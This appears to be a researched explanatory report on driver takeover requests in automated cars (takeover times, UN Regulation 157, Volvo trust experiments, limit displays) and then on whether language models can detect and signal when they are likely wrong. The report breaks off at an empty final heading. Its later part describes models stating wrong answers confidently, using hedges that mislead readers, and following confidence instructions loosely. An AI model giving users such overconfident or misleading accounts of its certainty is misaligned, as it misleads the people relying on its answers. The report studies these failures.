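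Handheld devices slow people down because the driver has to put the device somewhere and move their arms back to the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, a separate meta-analysis, also found longer takeover times after activities that occupied the hands, as well as after those that blocked the view of the road and those that called on different mental processes from driving. Gold and colleagues saw no significant difference between the tablet and the console screen, but with 28 drivers they could easily have missed one.

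Sound and vibration reach a driver who is looking elsewhere, but an icon may not. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant. For an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, a hands-free visual task and no other traffic to consider, the model estimates a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds. Removing the sound raises that to 2.66 seconds, and adding vibration lowers it to 1.80. Indicating where the hazard was did not shorten takeover times, though it might still improve the manoeuvre.

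Once a request is audible, refining the alert saves a fraction of a second. Keeping phones out of drivers' hands saves about as much or more, and practice saves a full second. Practice also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions. Their averages include second and third takeovers, while the owner of a Level 3 car might go months before the first unexpected one. Researchers also left drivers who never responded out of the means.

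### Why averages mislead

The time a car gives drivers to take over has to suit slow drivers as well as typical ones. In one condition of an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with no other task took a mean of 3.52 seconds to take over in heavy traffic after an audible request, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. Takeover times usually cluster at the fast end and trail off towards the slow end. A lognormal curve has this shape; the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve.

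With mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the two parameters of the curve are:

- σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) = ln(1 + 1.17²/3.52²) ≈ 0.105, so σ ≈ 0.324
- μ = ln *m* − σ²/2 ≈ 1.206

The 99th percentile takeover time is e^(μ + 2.326σ), or about 7.1 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car travels about 117 metres in the mean takeover time and about 236 metres in the 99th percentile time.

Körber and colleagues gave drivers 7 seconds to take over. On this curve, about 1% of drivers would not have deliberately touched the controls by then. Drivers also have to complete a manoeuvre in that time. If a safe lane change took 3 seconds, they would have to begin it within 4 seconds, and 29% would begin too late.

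These percentages are extrapolated from two numbers, so the true share of very slow responses could be smaller or larger. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from cases far beyond the 99th percentile, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and they decline to derive a safe time budget from their data. They found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had more widely spread times, with a correlation of 0.82. Anything that slows the typical driver is therefore likely to slow the slowest drivers even more.

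Takeover times vary even more when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton studied ordinary handovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) because earlier research had focused on emergencies and neglected more common events such as leaving a motorway. They had 26 people aged 20 to 52 drive a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, and issued requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, and were slower when they had been doing the task (Claims Journal, 2017).

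Much of that slowness was probably a choice. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues estimate that removing time pressure adds a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on how occupied the driver is. The driver who took 25.7 seconds might have responded much faster in an emergency. But a routine handover timed for the average driver will still hurry a large share of drivers, and Gold's experiment suggests how they will respond.

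### How much time to give

Liang and colleagues found that the time budgets recommended by different experimenters ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. They propose that takeover quality follows an inverted U. If the budget is too short, drivers overreact or crash. Quality improves as the budget grows past the time the driver needs, then levels off, and finally declines slowly. A very early request adds little safety, and a driver who looks up and sees an ordinary road may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

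The rising side of the curve has better support than the falling side. Of the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues compared, 8 recommended a time budget at least as long as the longest one they had tested, so those studies could not have found the point where more time stops helping. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable for a takeover that was both safe and efficient, but Yin and Pan found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues count comfort and efficiency as part of the outcome and expect safety to stay high on the falling side, so the decline is mostly due to annoyance unless drivers start ignoring requests. They present the curve as a hypothesis and describe experiments that could test it.

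No single figure will suit every driver and road, and they suggest that the car should calculate a budget each time:

*time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer*

The buffer is spare time for completing the manoeuvre and for errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from recommended budgets and got an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This buffer probably reflects which budgets researchers chose to test as much as what drivers need. In a more direct test, Li and colleagues tried buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

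An adaptive budget would require the car to predict how long its driver will take to respond, perhaps using a camera that shows whether they are holding a phone. The car would also have to detect the limit early enough. At 120 km/h, a budget of 8.65 seconds, the sum of the two averages, means detecting trouble 288 metres ahead. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend prioritising work on longer-range sensors and cars that send each other warnings over designing new kinds of alert.

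### What the UN requires of a Level 3 car

Regulators have had to choose actual numbers. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version applied up to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 raised that to 130 km/h. The regulation calls a takeover request a *transition demand* and distinguishes three occasions for one:

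- **Planned events**, such as the exit from a motorway. The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing.
- **Unplanned events**, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. The demand must come as soon as the system detects the event.
- **Failures** that keep the system from meeting the regulation. Here too the demand must follow immediately on detection.

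The car must keep driving after it issues the demand, though it may slow down. Any film or game on its built-in displays must stop at once. The demand must escalate within 4 seconds. If the driver still has not taken over, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. This may begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². That place may be its own lane if it cannot change lanes. The driver can take over at any point. Otherwise, the system switches off after the car stops and stays unavailable until someone restarts the engine.

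Under these rules, a car travelling at a steady 130 km/h would have to announce a planned exit at least 524 metres in advance. It would cover 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s².

The car must also check beforehand that someone could respond. It issues a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a separate warning, followed by a transition demand within 15 seconds. Unlike BlueCruise's monitoring, this allows the driver to look away for as long as they like, provided they are awake and in position.

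If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car itself to brake, as hard as it can if necessary, or steer clear. A car doing 120 km/h that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 111 metres, and the drivers in Gold's experiment were at least 167 metres from the crash when they got the request. A car that met the regulation and detected the obstacle would therefore have had to avoid it without the driver's help. Much of the research thus tests a harsher handover than these rules allow. A driver who needs 7 seconds to take over is in much less danger if the car keeps driving competently for longer than that.

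According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), the UN adopted a supplement to the regulation in 2025 that limited ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a further proposal to exempt lane keeping systems already approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving systems.

### Simulators and real roads

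Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. People in a simulator know that a crash can't hurt them, which may make them slower to respond. But they may respond faster than ordinary owners because they know they are in an experiment and have been driving for only minutes, so a request surprises them less. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect probably carries over to the road even where the number of seconds does not.

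Drivers appear to take over faster on real roads. Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds from their figures, less than half the average in the pooled studies. But this comparison is weak evidence about simulators, because the people at the wheel were probably test drivers, whose job was to watch the automation and step in, and they weren't watching a film. An owner who has used a Level 3 car for a year without incident is in a different situation, and neither set of data includes many such owners.

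### Requests that come too late

Takeover time is measured from the request, so it leaves out any delay in the car detecting its limit. Gold and colleagues could assume reliable detection because they had scripted the crash.

In tests of two real vehicles, the takeover requests came far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes situations in which the cars reached the limits of their steering automation and left their lane. On average over three scenarios, one car issued its request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The fastest of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds, so a louder tone or better driver training would not have made these requests useful.

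Regulation 157 addresses the problem by requiring the system to "recognise all situations in which it needs to transition the control back". Makers must declare the types of situation that will trigger a demand to take over and demonstrate the system's safety to the testing body. But the minimum risk manoeuvre depends on the same detection as the demand, because it starts when the driver has not answered a demand or the system has registered a severe failure. In a silent failure, the car therefore neither asks for help nor pulls over, even though the driver was allowed to look away.

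## Does telling people the limits in advance, or showing them continuously, work?

When a car fails silently, the driver has to recognise the limit unaided, which should be easier if they already know what the car cannot do. Makers can teach this in manuals and training, or they can install a display that shows how well the automation is working. We can't learn from the BlueCruise crashes whether knowing about a limit helps, because Ford's manual left out the 65 mph rule. Researchers at Volvo tested this more directly by teaching drivers about a limit and then observing them as the car approached it.

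### Thirty minutes of faultless driving

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a Swedish test track while the car steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around a stationary object, either an inflatable dummy car or a full garbage bag, leaving the driver about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, to avoid it. The object had also been briefly visible about 8 seconds earlier, as the cars passed over a crest.

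In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it. The car gave no reminders to watch the road. Eleven drivers looked away for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the lead car swerved. This time the car braked by itself, 2 seconds before it would have hit the dummy. Only one driver had started steering by then.

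The other 76 drivers had to avoid the object themselves, because the car would neither brake nor warn them. Sixteen of them read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their duty to supervise it. The remaining 60 had half an hour of training, mostly in a classroom and up to two weeks beforehand. They were told that the car did not detect objects in the road and that they would have to brake or steer to avoid them. All 76 got a reminder if they looked away for too long, and 30 also got one if they let go of the wheel for more than 5 seconds.

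| Preparation | Reminders about | Object | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes | Dummy car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Dummy car | 5 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |

The reminders changed what drivers did with their eyes and hands. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the object, drivers who got reminders were watching the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Nearly all the drivers who had to hold the wheel were holding it. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit an object they were looking at, and those with their hands on the wheel did no better than the rest.

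With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 19% and 39%. A bigger problem is that no untrained group faced the same test. The car braked for everyone in the first experiment, so nobody knows how many of those drivers would have crashed. More than a quarter of the drivers crashed despite the training, but it may have prevented other crashes. The closest comparison is between the 16 drivers who read the manual, of whom 31% crashed, and the 15 trained drivers who met the same bag with the same kind of reminder, of whom 27% crashed. These groups are too small to reveal even a fairly large benefit of training. The course was also never driven without automation, so we don't know how many people would have hit such an object anyway.

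### Did the drivers expect the car to act?

Victor and colleagues think the drivers who crashed saw the object and wrongly predicted that the car would deal with it. Those drivers rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among drivers who avoided the object. Some said they felt safe because the car had kept its lane and distance so well. In an analysis by Gustavsson and colleagues, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it would not.

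In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used the video of the same 76 drivers to time each step of their reactions. They classed 46 drivers as high-trust and 26 as low-trust, with 4 in between.

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who crashed | 21 of 46 | 0 of 26 |
| Median first sign of surprise | 7.6 s before the object | 7.3 s before |
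| Median time of putting hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 s before | 2.4 s before |
| Median time of first steering | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before |

Both groups noticed something at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers waited longer to act. Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with the theory that the brain continuously predicts what it is about to see. An object's image grows as the car approaches, and the driver acts when the image has grown more than expected. Someone who expects the car to brake lets the image grow for longer before concluding that something is wrong.

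However, the drivers rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have affected their ratings. Drivers who had just hit the dummy car may have cited trust to explain the crash, and those who had swerved knew they hadn't relied on the car to avoid it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not proof of a cause.

An experiment on adaptive cruise control by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues avoids this problem. The system failed without warning when the car ahead braked, and its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic. Only the adaptive cruise control users had reason to expect the car to brake, and that difference doesn't depend on what drivers reported afterwards. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the trust ratings are that drivers respond later when they expect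 the car to act.

Behaviour recorded before the Volvo crashes is also free of hindsight, but it complicates the explanation. In Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, three patterns among 54 of the drivers went with a higher risk of crashing:

- looking at the road ahead relatively little during the drive
- keeping the gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road
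- taking a long time to look up after an attention reminder

An algorithm that combined the three patterns identified the drivers who crashed very well, though it would need testing on drivers who weren't used to develop it. Looking at the road too little was the most common pattern, and 70% of the drivers who crashed showed it. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7% of the others. Almost everyone was watching the road in the final 2 seconds, so the drivers who crashed did have their eyes on the object, but some had only just looked up. Inattention and a mistaken expectation probably both contributed, and the expectation may have caused some of the inattention, since a driver who thinks the car will cope has less reason to watch.

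The setting may have made drivers more passive than they would be on a real road. Two researchers sat in the back, and some of the drivers who crashed said that hitting the object in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. But an owner has far longer than 30 minutes to come to rely on a car. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), most drivers who had spent a couple of hours on public roads did not intervene when a hazard suddenly appeared. The car swerved around the hazard itself, so they were right not to intervene, but they couldn't have been sure of that in advance.

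### What training changes

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, varied what drivers were told about a car independently of what it could do. They ran the study at Virginia Tech with 96 drivers and an Infiniti whose steering they could adjust. In the better setting, the car stayed centred in its lane and handled most curves. In the worse one, it wandered between the lane markings and needed help on curves. They told half the drivers in each setting that they would "likely need to intervene", and the other half that they might have to do so in "rare circumstances", so the description was accurate for only half the drivers.

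During 45 minutes on public roads, drivers whose training led them to expect capable steering had about three times the odds of the other group of keeping their hands off the wheel for most of a 15-second sample. The steering they actually had made no difference. The same gap appeared on a test track just before a staged emergency. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratio running from 1 (no difference) to about 9. On the track, drivers with the better steering also looked away for about one second more in every 15 if the training had told them it was good.

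In the emergency, either a safety driver in the back seat used a hidden steering wheel to steer the car partly out of its lane, or the car ahead swerved to reveal a much slower one. There was no alert. Training had no significant effect on how quickly drivers dealt with the event, and 13 had not reacted when the experimenter stepped in after 6 seconds. This was a weak test of whether warnings help in an emergency, because the two versions of the training differed only in their claims about steering, and the cruise control was able to slow for the slower car. Several drivers said they had waited to "see what the car would do", and waiting did no harm in the event with the slower car.

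Advance information seems to most influence the habits drivers form before they have much experience of the car, such as where they keep their hands. A rule like "hold the wheel" also applies all the time, so drivers don't have to decide when to follow it. A warning that the car will not stop for objects in the road is harder to use. After half an hour in which the car has needed no help, the driver has to remember the warning and act on it within a few seconds. Like the standing disclaimer under a chatbot's answers, it doesn't show whether a particular case is dangerous. Victor and colleagues suggest that the trust people build up while driving may override what they learned in training.

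Drivers can also learn a false rule from successful experience. Russell and colleagues describe a simulator study by Itoh (2012) in which some drivers expected adaptive cruise control to brake for a car that was already standing still. Itoh thought they expected this because they had repeatedly watched the system slow down behind cars that were coming to a stop. BlueCruise owners could have learned the same rule.

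Everyday use corrects some mistaken beliefs. In another simulator study, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave drivers one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was accurate, one left out possible failures, and one listed problems that would never occur. The misinformed drivers' understanding became more accurate as they used the system, but the initial description had a lasting effect on trust and acceptance. Drivers given incorrect information eventually trusted the system less than those given an accurate description, which is a reason not to list every conceivable problem in a manual. However, driving can only correct beliefs about situations that come up. If a limit matters only once in several years, the manual may be the driver's only source of information about it, and the driver may have forgotten it by then.

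### Failures without an alert

If drivers act late because they are waiting for the car, an alert at the moment of failure should help. *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 64 drivers in a simulator. The car had Level 2 automation and travelled at 65 mph in a line of three vehicles, one second behind the car in front. After 5 miles, the car in front either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. Half the drivers got a sound and a visual request to take over, and the rest got no alert. Each driver faced four such events, two of them more urgent than the others.

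Median takeover times were longer without the alert in every condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. The alert also did not significantly change how close drivers came to a collision. This is surprising, because the pooled takeover experiments suggest that a request to take over saves about half a second, and McDonald and colleagues' own review of 83 articles lists such requests among the strongest influences on takeover time.

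Several features of the experiment made silent failures look less harmful than they may be. The researchers had told the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused on the drive. Each driver also knew after the first event or two that more were likely. The analysis excluded the 11 of 256 drives that ended in a crash, where an alert might have mattered most. McDonald and colleagues call the result a "best case scenario" for silent failures. It suggests that an alert adds little for drivers who are already watching and expecting trouble, but is weak evidence about drivers who expect none.

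Holding the wheel may help more with steering errors than with obstacles. It made no detectable difference to whether Volvo's drivers steered around an object. But Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) found that when the system failed silently and the car drifted out of its lane, drivers intervened more successfully if the system had made them hold the wheel after they ignored visual reminders. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver holding the wheel may correct a sudden steering error by reflex. There is no comparable reflex for an object that the car is steadily approaching.

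### Showing the limits continuously

Unlike a manual, a display can change as the car approaches a limit. Seppelt and Lee (2007), in *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible*, gave simulator drivers a graphic that changed with the distance to the car ahead and how fast the gap was closing. When the cruise control could not brake hard enough, drivers with the graphic braked sooner and more consistently, and none of them crashed. In traffic, they also tended to switch the system off before it reached its limit.

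Other displays have shown how certain the automation is. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed some simulator drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. Those drivers had more time left before a collision when the automation failed, were more aware that it could fail, and trusted it more. But in Helldin and colleagues' simulator study of 59 drivers, *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs* (2013), those who could see how able the car was to keep driving itself trusted it less than the others did. They also took over faster when they had to, even though they spent less time looking at the road.

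That combination would suit a Level 3 car but would be dangerous in a Level 2 car, because a reassuring display could make the driver look up less often.

A visual display also competes with whatever else the driver is looking at. In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze and colleagues showed uncertainty as a beating heart with a number while simulator drivers worked on a visual search task. Drivers adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed and took over more safely, but the display increased their workload and interfered with the search task.

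Sound and vibration could convey some of this information without making the driver look at a screen. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) compared a multimodal interface that indicated the limits of partial automation with a basic visual one over three simulator sessions. The multimodal interface improved drivers' attention and their awareness of what the automation was doing. It also raised their trust. These effects depended on the situation in which the automation cut out. Higher trust is not necessarily an improvement, since all the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiments were in the high-trust group.

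These simulator results show that drivers can use a good indicator, but not that a real car could supply one. In a simulator, the experimenter plans the failure and can make the display change in time. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash detected the stopped car only just before impact, so a confidence display could have looked normal until it was too late, and might have strengthened the driver's belief that the road was clear. Continuous displays are better suited to limits that a car can measure as they approach, such as fading lane markings, heavy rain or a gap that is closing too fast for the car's brakes.

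### Learning from a failure

If trouble-free driving teaches people to expect more of the same, going through a failure might teach them to be careful. After the staged emergency, the odds that Russell and colleagues' drivers kept their hands off the wheel for most of a sample fell by about half. The share of time they spent looking away from the road fell by about 3 percentage points overall and by 8 points while they were watching videos. These changes occurred even though the researchers had assured them that no more surprises were planned. The drivers' trust ratings did not fall significantly, so their behavior changed more than their stated trust in the car. However, the study had no comparison group that skipped the emergency, so part of the change may have come from spending longer on the track.

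Practice also improves takeovers. In McDonald and colleagues' review, drivers with more takeover practice responded sooner, manoeuvred less violently and crashed less often. But most of this practice was with events much like the ones drivers faced later. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020) points out that people who repeatedly meet the same few failures can become highly practised at handling those.

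In the Volvo experiments, experiencing one kind of failure did not visibly protect drivers from a different kind, though the evidence is slight. Halfway through their drive, the 16 drivers who had read the manual experienced the car drifting into the next lane, and 6 of them did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the garbage bag, compared with 4 of the 15 trained drivers who had not experienced a drift and did not have to hold the wheel. The two groups had also received different instruction. Some drivers may even have learned the wrong lesson from the drift, because the car eventually steered itself back if they did nothing.

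Experiencing a failure is thus better supported than a verbal warning as a way to make drivers more watchful, at least for the rest of the same session. A driving course could apply this by having the car fail to brake for a dummy vehicle, with an instructor ready to step in. None of these experiments tested whether the effect would last through months of uneventful driving.

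## Can a language model tell when it is likely to be wrong, and say so?

A car's display can warn the driver only about limits that the car can measure. Similarly, a language model can warn a user that an answer may be wrong only if something in its computation differs between its right and wrong answers.

A model can have information about when it is likely to be wrong and still fail to warn anyone. For example, a chatbot might assign a low probability to a court citation and still state it confidently. Researchers therefore test separately whether a model has this information, whether the information affects what the model does, such as answering or declining, and whether the model tells the user.

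### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. The most direct measure of its confidence in an answer is the probability it gave to the answer's tokens. This measure takes almost no extra computation, but it reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the facts. For example, a model may give one date a high probability overall but split that probability between "1912" and "in 1912", which makes either version look less certain than the date is.

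Another method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see how often the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* refines this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* that sampling is slow and takes a lot of computation, and their own comparison needed five samples per question.

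The model can also state its confidence, either as a number or as a hedge such as "probably". Chatbot users usually see only this verbalized uncertainty. But a stated 90% is generated text, and it may not match the token probabilities or the agreement among samples.

### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states 90% confidence in five of its answers and 60% in the other five.

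| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 60% | 2 | 3 | 40% |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |accuracy_*b* − confidence_*b*|

Here *N* is the number of answers and *n_b* is the number in group *b*. The example gives 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

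The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p_i* − *y_i*)²

For each answer, *p_i* is the stated confidence and *y_i* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81. The two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The sum is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.225. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25.

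*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

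The three scores react differently when someone changes the labels on the same ten answers.

| Labels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as stated | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40%, the measured accuracy | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The last row combines a perfect ECE with a useless AUROC, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence of a useful limit signal.

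### The first tests

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that the probabilities large models assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were correct, provided the questions were suitably formatted. They also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Separately, they trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before giving one. These predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where they were poorly calibrated.

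In the same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state a confidence level with its answers to arithmetic problems (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*). The training labels came from the model's own accuracy on each type of problem. Its stated confidence stayed moderately calibrated on types of arithmetic left out of the training. Arithmetic is a favourable case, though, because its problems sort neatly into easier and harder types, unlike most questions people ask a chatbot.

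### Answering or declining

Neither paper settled whether a model uses its confidence without being trained to. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models, mainly GPT-4o, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. GPT-4o correctly answered 63.7% of 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

Its raw token probabilities were far too high. The researchers corrected them by *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's score for each option by a constant (4.1 fitted best) before turning the scores into probabilities. This shrinks a raw 99% to about 57% if the other three options share the remaining 1% equally. Like the relabelling in the ten-answer example, it leaves AUROC unchanged. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the corrected figures had an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90.

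The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline. They warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first round was about ten times as strong a predictor of which questions it declined as any alternative the researchers tried, such as the question's difficulty or wording.

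So the information affected GPT-4o's behaviour, but the model used it poorly. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Wrong answers fell by 22.9 percentage points and right answers by 33.7, which implies that it would have got roughly 60% of the declined questions right. A user with a 50% chance of answering those questions correctly alone would have done better with the model's answers. If the confidence figures for right and wrong answers each followed a bell curve, a strict cut-off on a signal with an AUROC of 0.90 would have given about 94% accuracy on the same number of answers. This comparison is rough because the AUROC comes from other questions and the misleading warning may have made the model decline for reasons besides low confidence.

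To test whether a model's internal confidence affects its decision to answer, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. Activations are the numbers a model computes while turning a question into an answer. The researchers averaged them over 25 questions the model had answered correctly and confidently, then subtracted the average for 25 it had answered correctly but hesitantly. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions made the model decline less often, and subtracting it made the model decline more often. The model declined 28.2% of questions with no change, 66.5% with the largest subtraction and 7.0% with the largest addition. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the largest subtraction and 53.7% with the largest addition.

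This is good evidence that something like confidence drives abstention, but it is less clear exactly what the researchers added. They had sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline, so what they added may have included an inclination to decline as well as doubt about the answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to shifted confidence and 26% to a change in how confident the model had to be before it answered.

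The models only loosely followed instructions about how sure they should be before answering. GPT-4o, told to answer if it was more than 46% sure, still declined about half the time when its calibrated confidence was 80%. The same instruction hardly affected Gemma until the researchers reworded it. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions in the earlier test. A developer who writes "say so if you are less than 80% sure" into a prompt can't assume the model will apply that threshold.

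### What the words convey

Kumaran and colleagues also had each model rate its confidence in its answers on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". In all four models, these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did. But the ratings helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, so they reflected something that influenced the models' behaviour. A user who saw only the ratings would still have had a less reliable guide to whether an answer was right than the token probabilities.

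The form of the statement matters too. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 450 short puzzles. In a typical one, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the story rules out one or two of them. The pencil must be in the third box if two are ruled out, but might be in either remaining box if only one is. The story left the answer open in 300 of the puzzles, and the model was often certain anyway.

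| How the model could express doubt | Wrongly certain |
|---|---|
| In words, such as "might" | 14% |
| By answering "I don't know" | 27% |
| By a score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 80% |

The format may explain part of the difference. The model gave its score without first giving an answer, so some of the 5s could have expressed certainty that the puzzle had no definite solution. It also ran without step-by-step reasoning, and other researchers have found that such reasoning reduces overconfidence. Noticing that a story leaves a question open is also a different skill from noticing that one's own memory of a fact is unreliable. The 80% figure is a reason to distrust bare confidence scores from small models, but it is weak evidence about a large model that reasons before it answers.

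Mazzaccara and colleagues then looked for *features*, recurring patterns in the model's activations, that correlated with certainty or doubt. Suppressing the 20 features most closely tied to doubt turned nearly every correct "might" into an assertion, while suppressing the 20 most closely tied to certainty changed nothing. They concluded that Qwen3-4B is assertive by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides that default. Strengthening the doubt features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences and 30 of 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 wrongly certain scores. The researchers strengthened the features only on puzzles they knew the model had got wrong, which a developer could not do for a live question.

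One problem with verbal hedges is that readers interpret them differently. Duan and colleagues collected published ratings of 115 expressions, each rated by an average of 336 people. They then examined GPT-4o's use of such expressions in answers to science questions and calculated the value for each expression that would best predict whether the answers were right.

| Expression | Probability people understand | Value that best fits GPT-4o's answers |
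|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

The values in the last column are too crude to take literally. The 0% for "likely" would mean that an answer hedged only with that word was never right, and several unrelated expressions share the same value, which suggests that the model used some of them rarely. The order is more informative. Of "almost certain", "very likely" and "I think", the best sign that GPT-4o's answer was right was "I think", although to a reader it sounds less sure than the other two, which sound much alike.

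Scored by the meanings people give the words, GPT-4o's hedges had an AUROC of only 0.41 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A reader who trusted the more confident-sounding answers would have done slightly worse than by choosing at random. Refitting the values assigned to the hedges raised the AUROC to about 0.6. On the science questions it reached 0.70, higher than two measures based on token probabilities. The hedges thus carried some information, but to use it, a reader would have needed to know how GPT-4o's use of the words differed from people's.

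### Frontier models in late 2026

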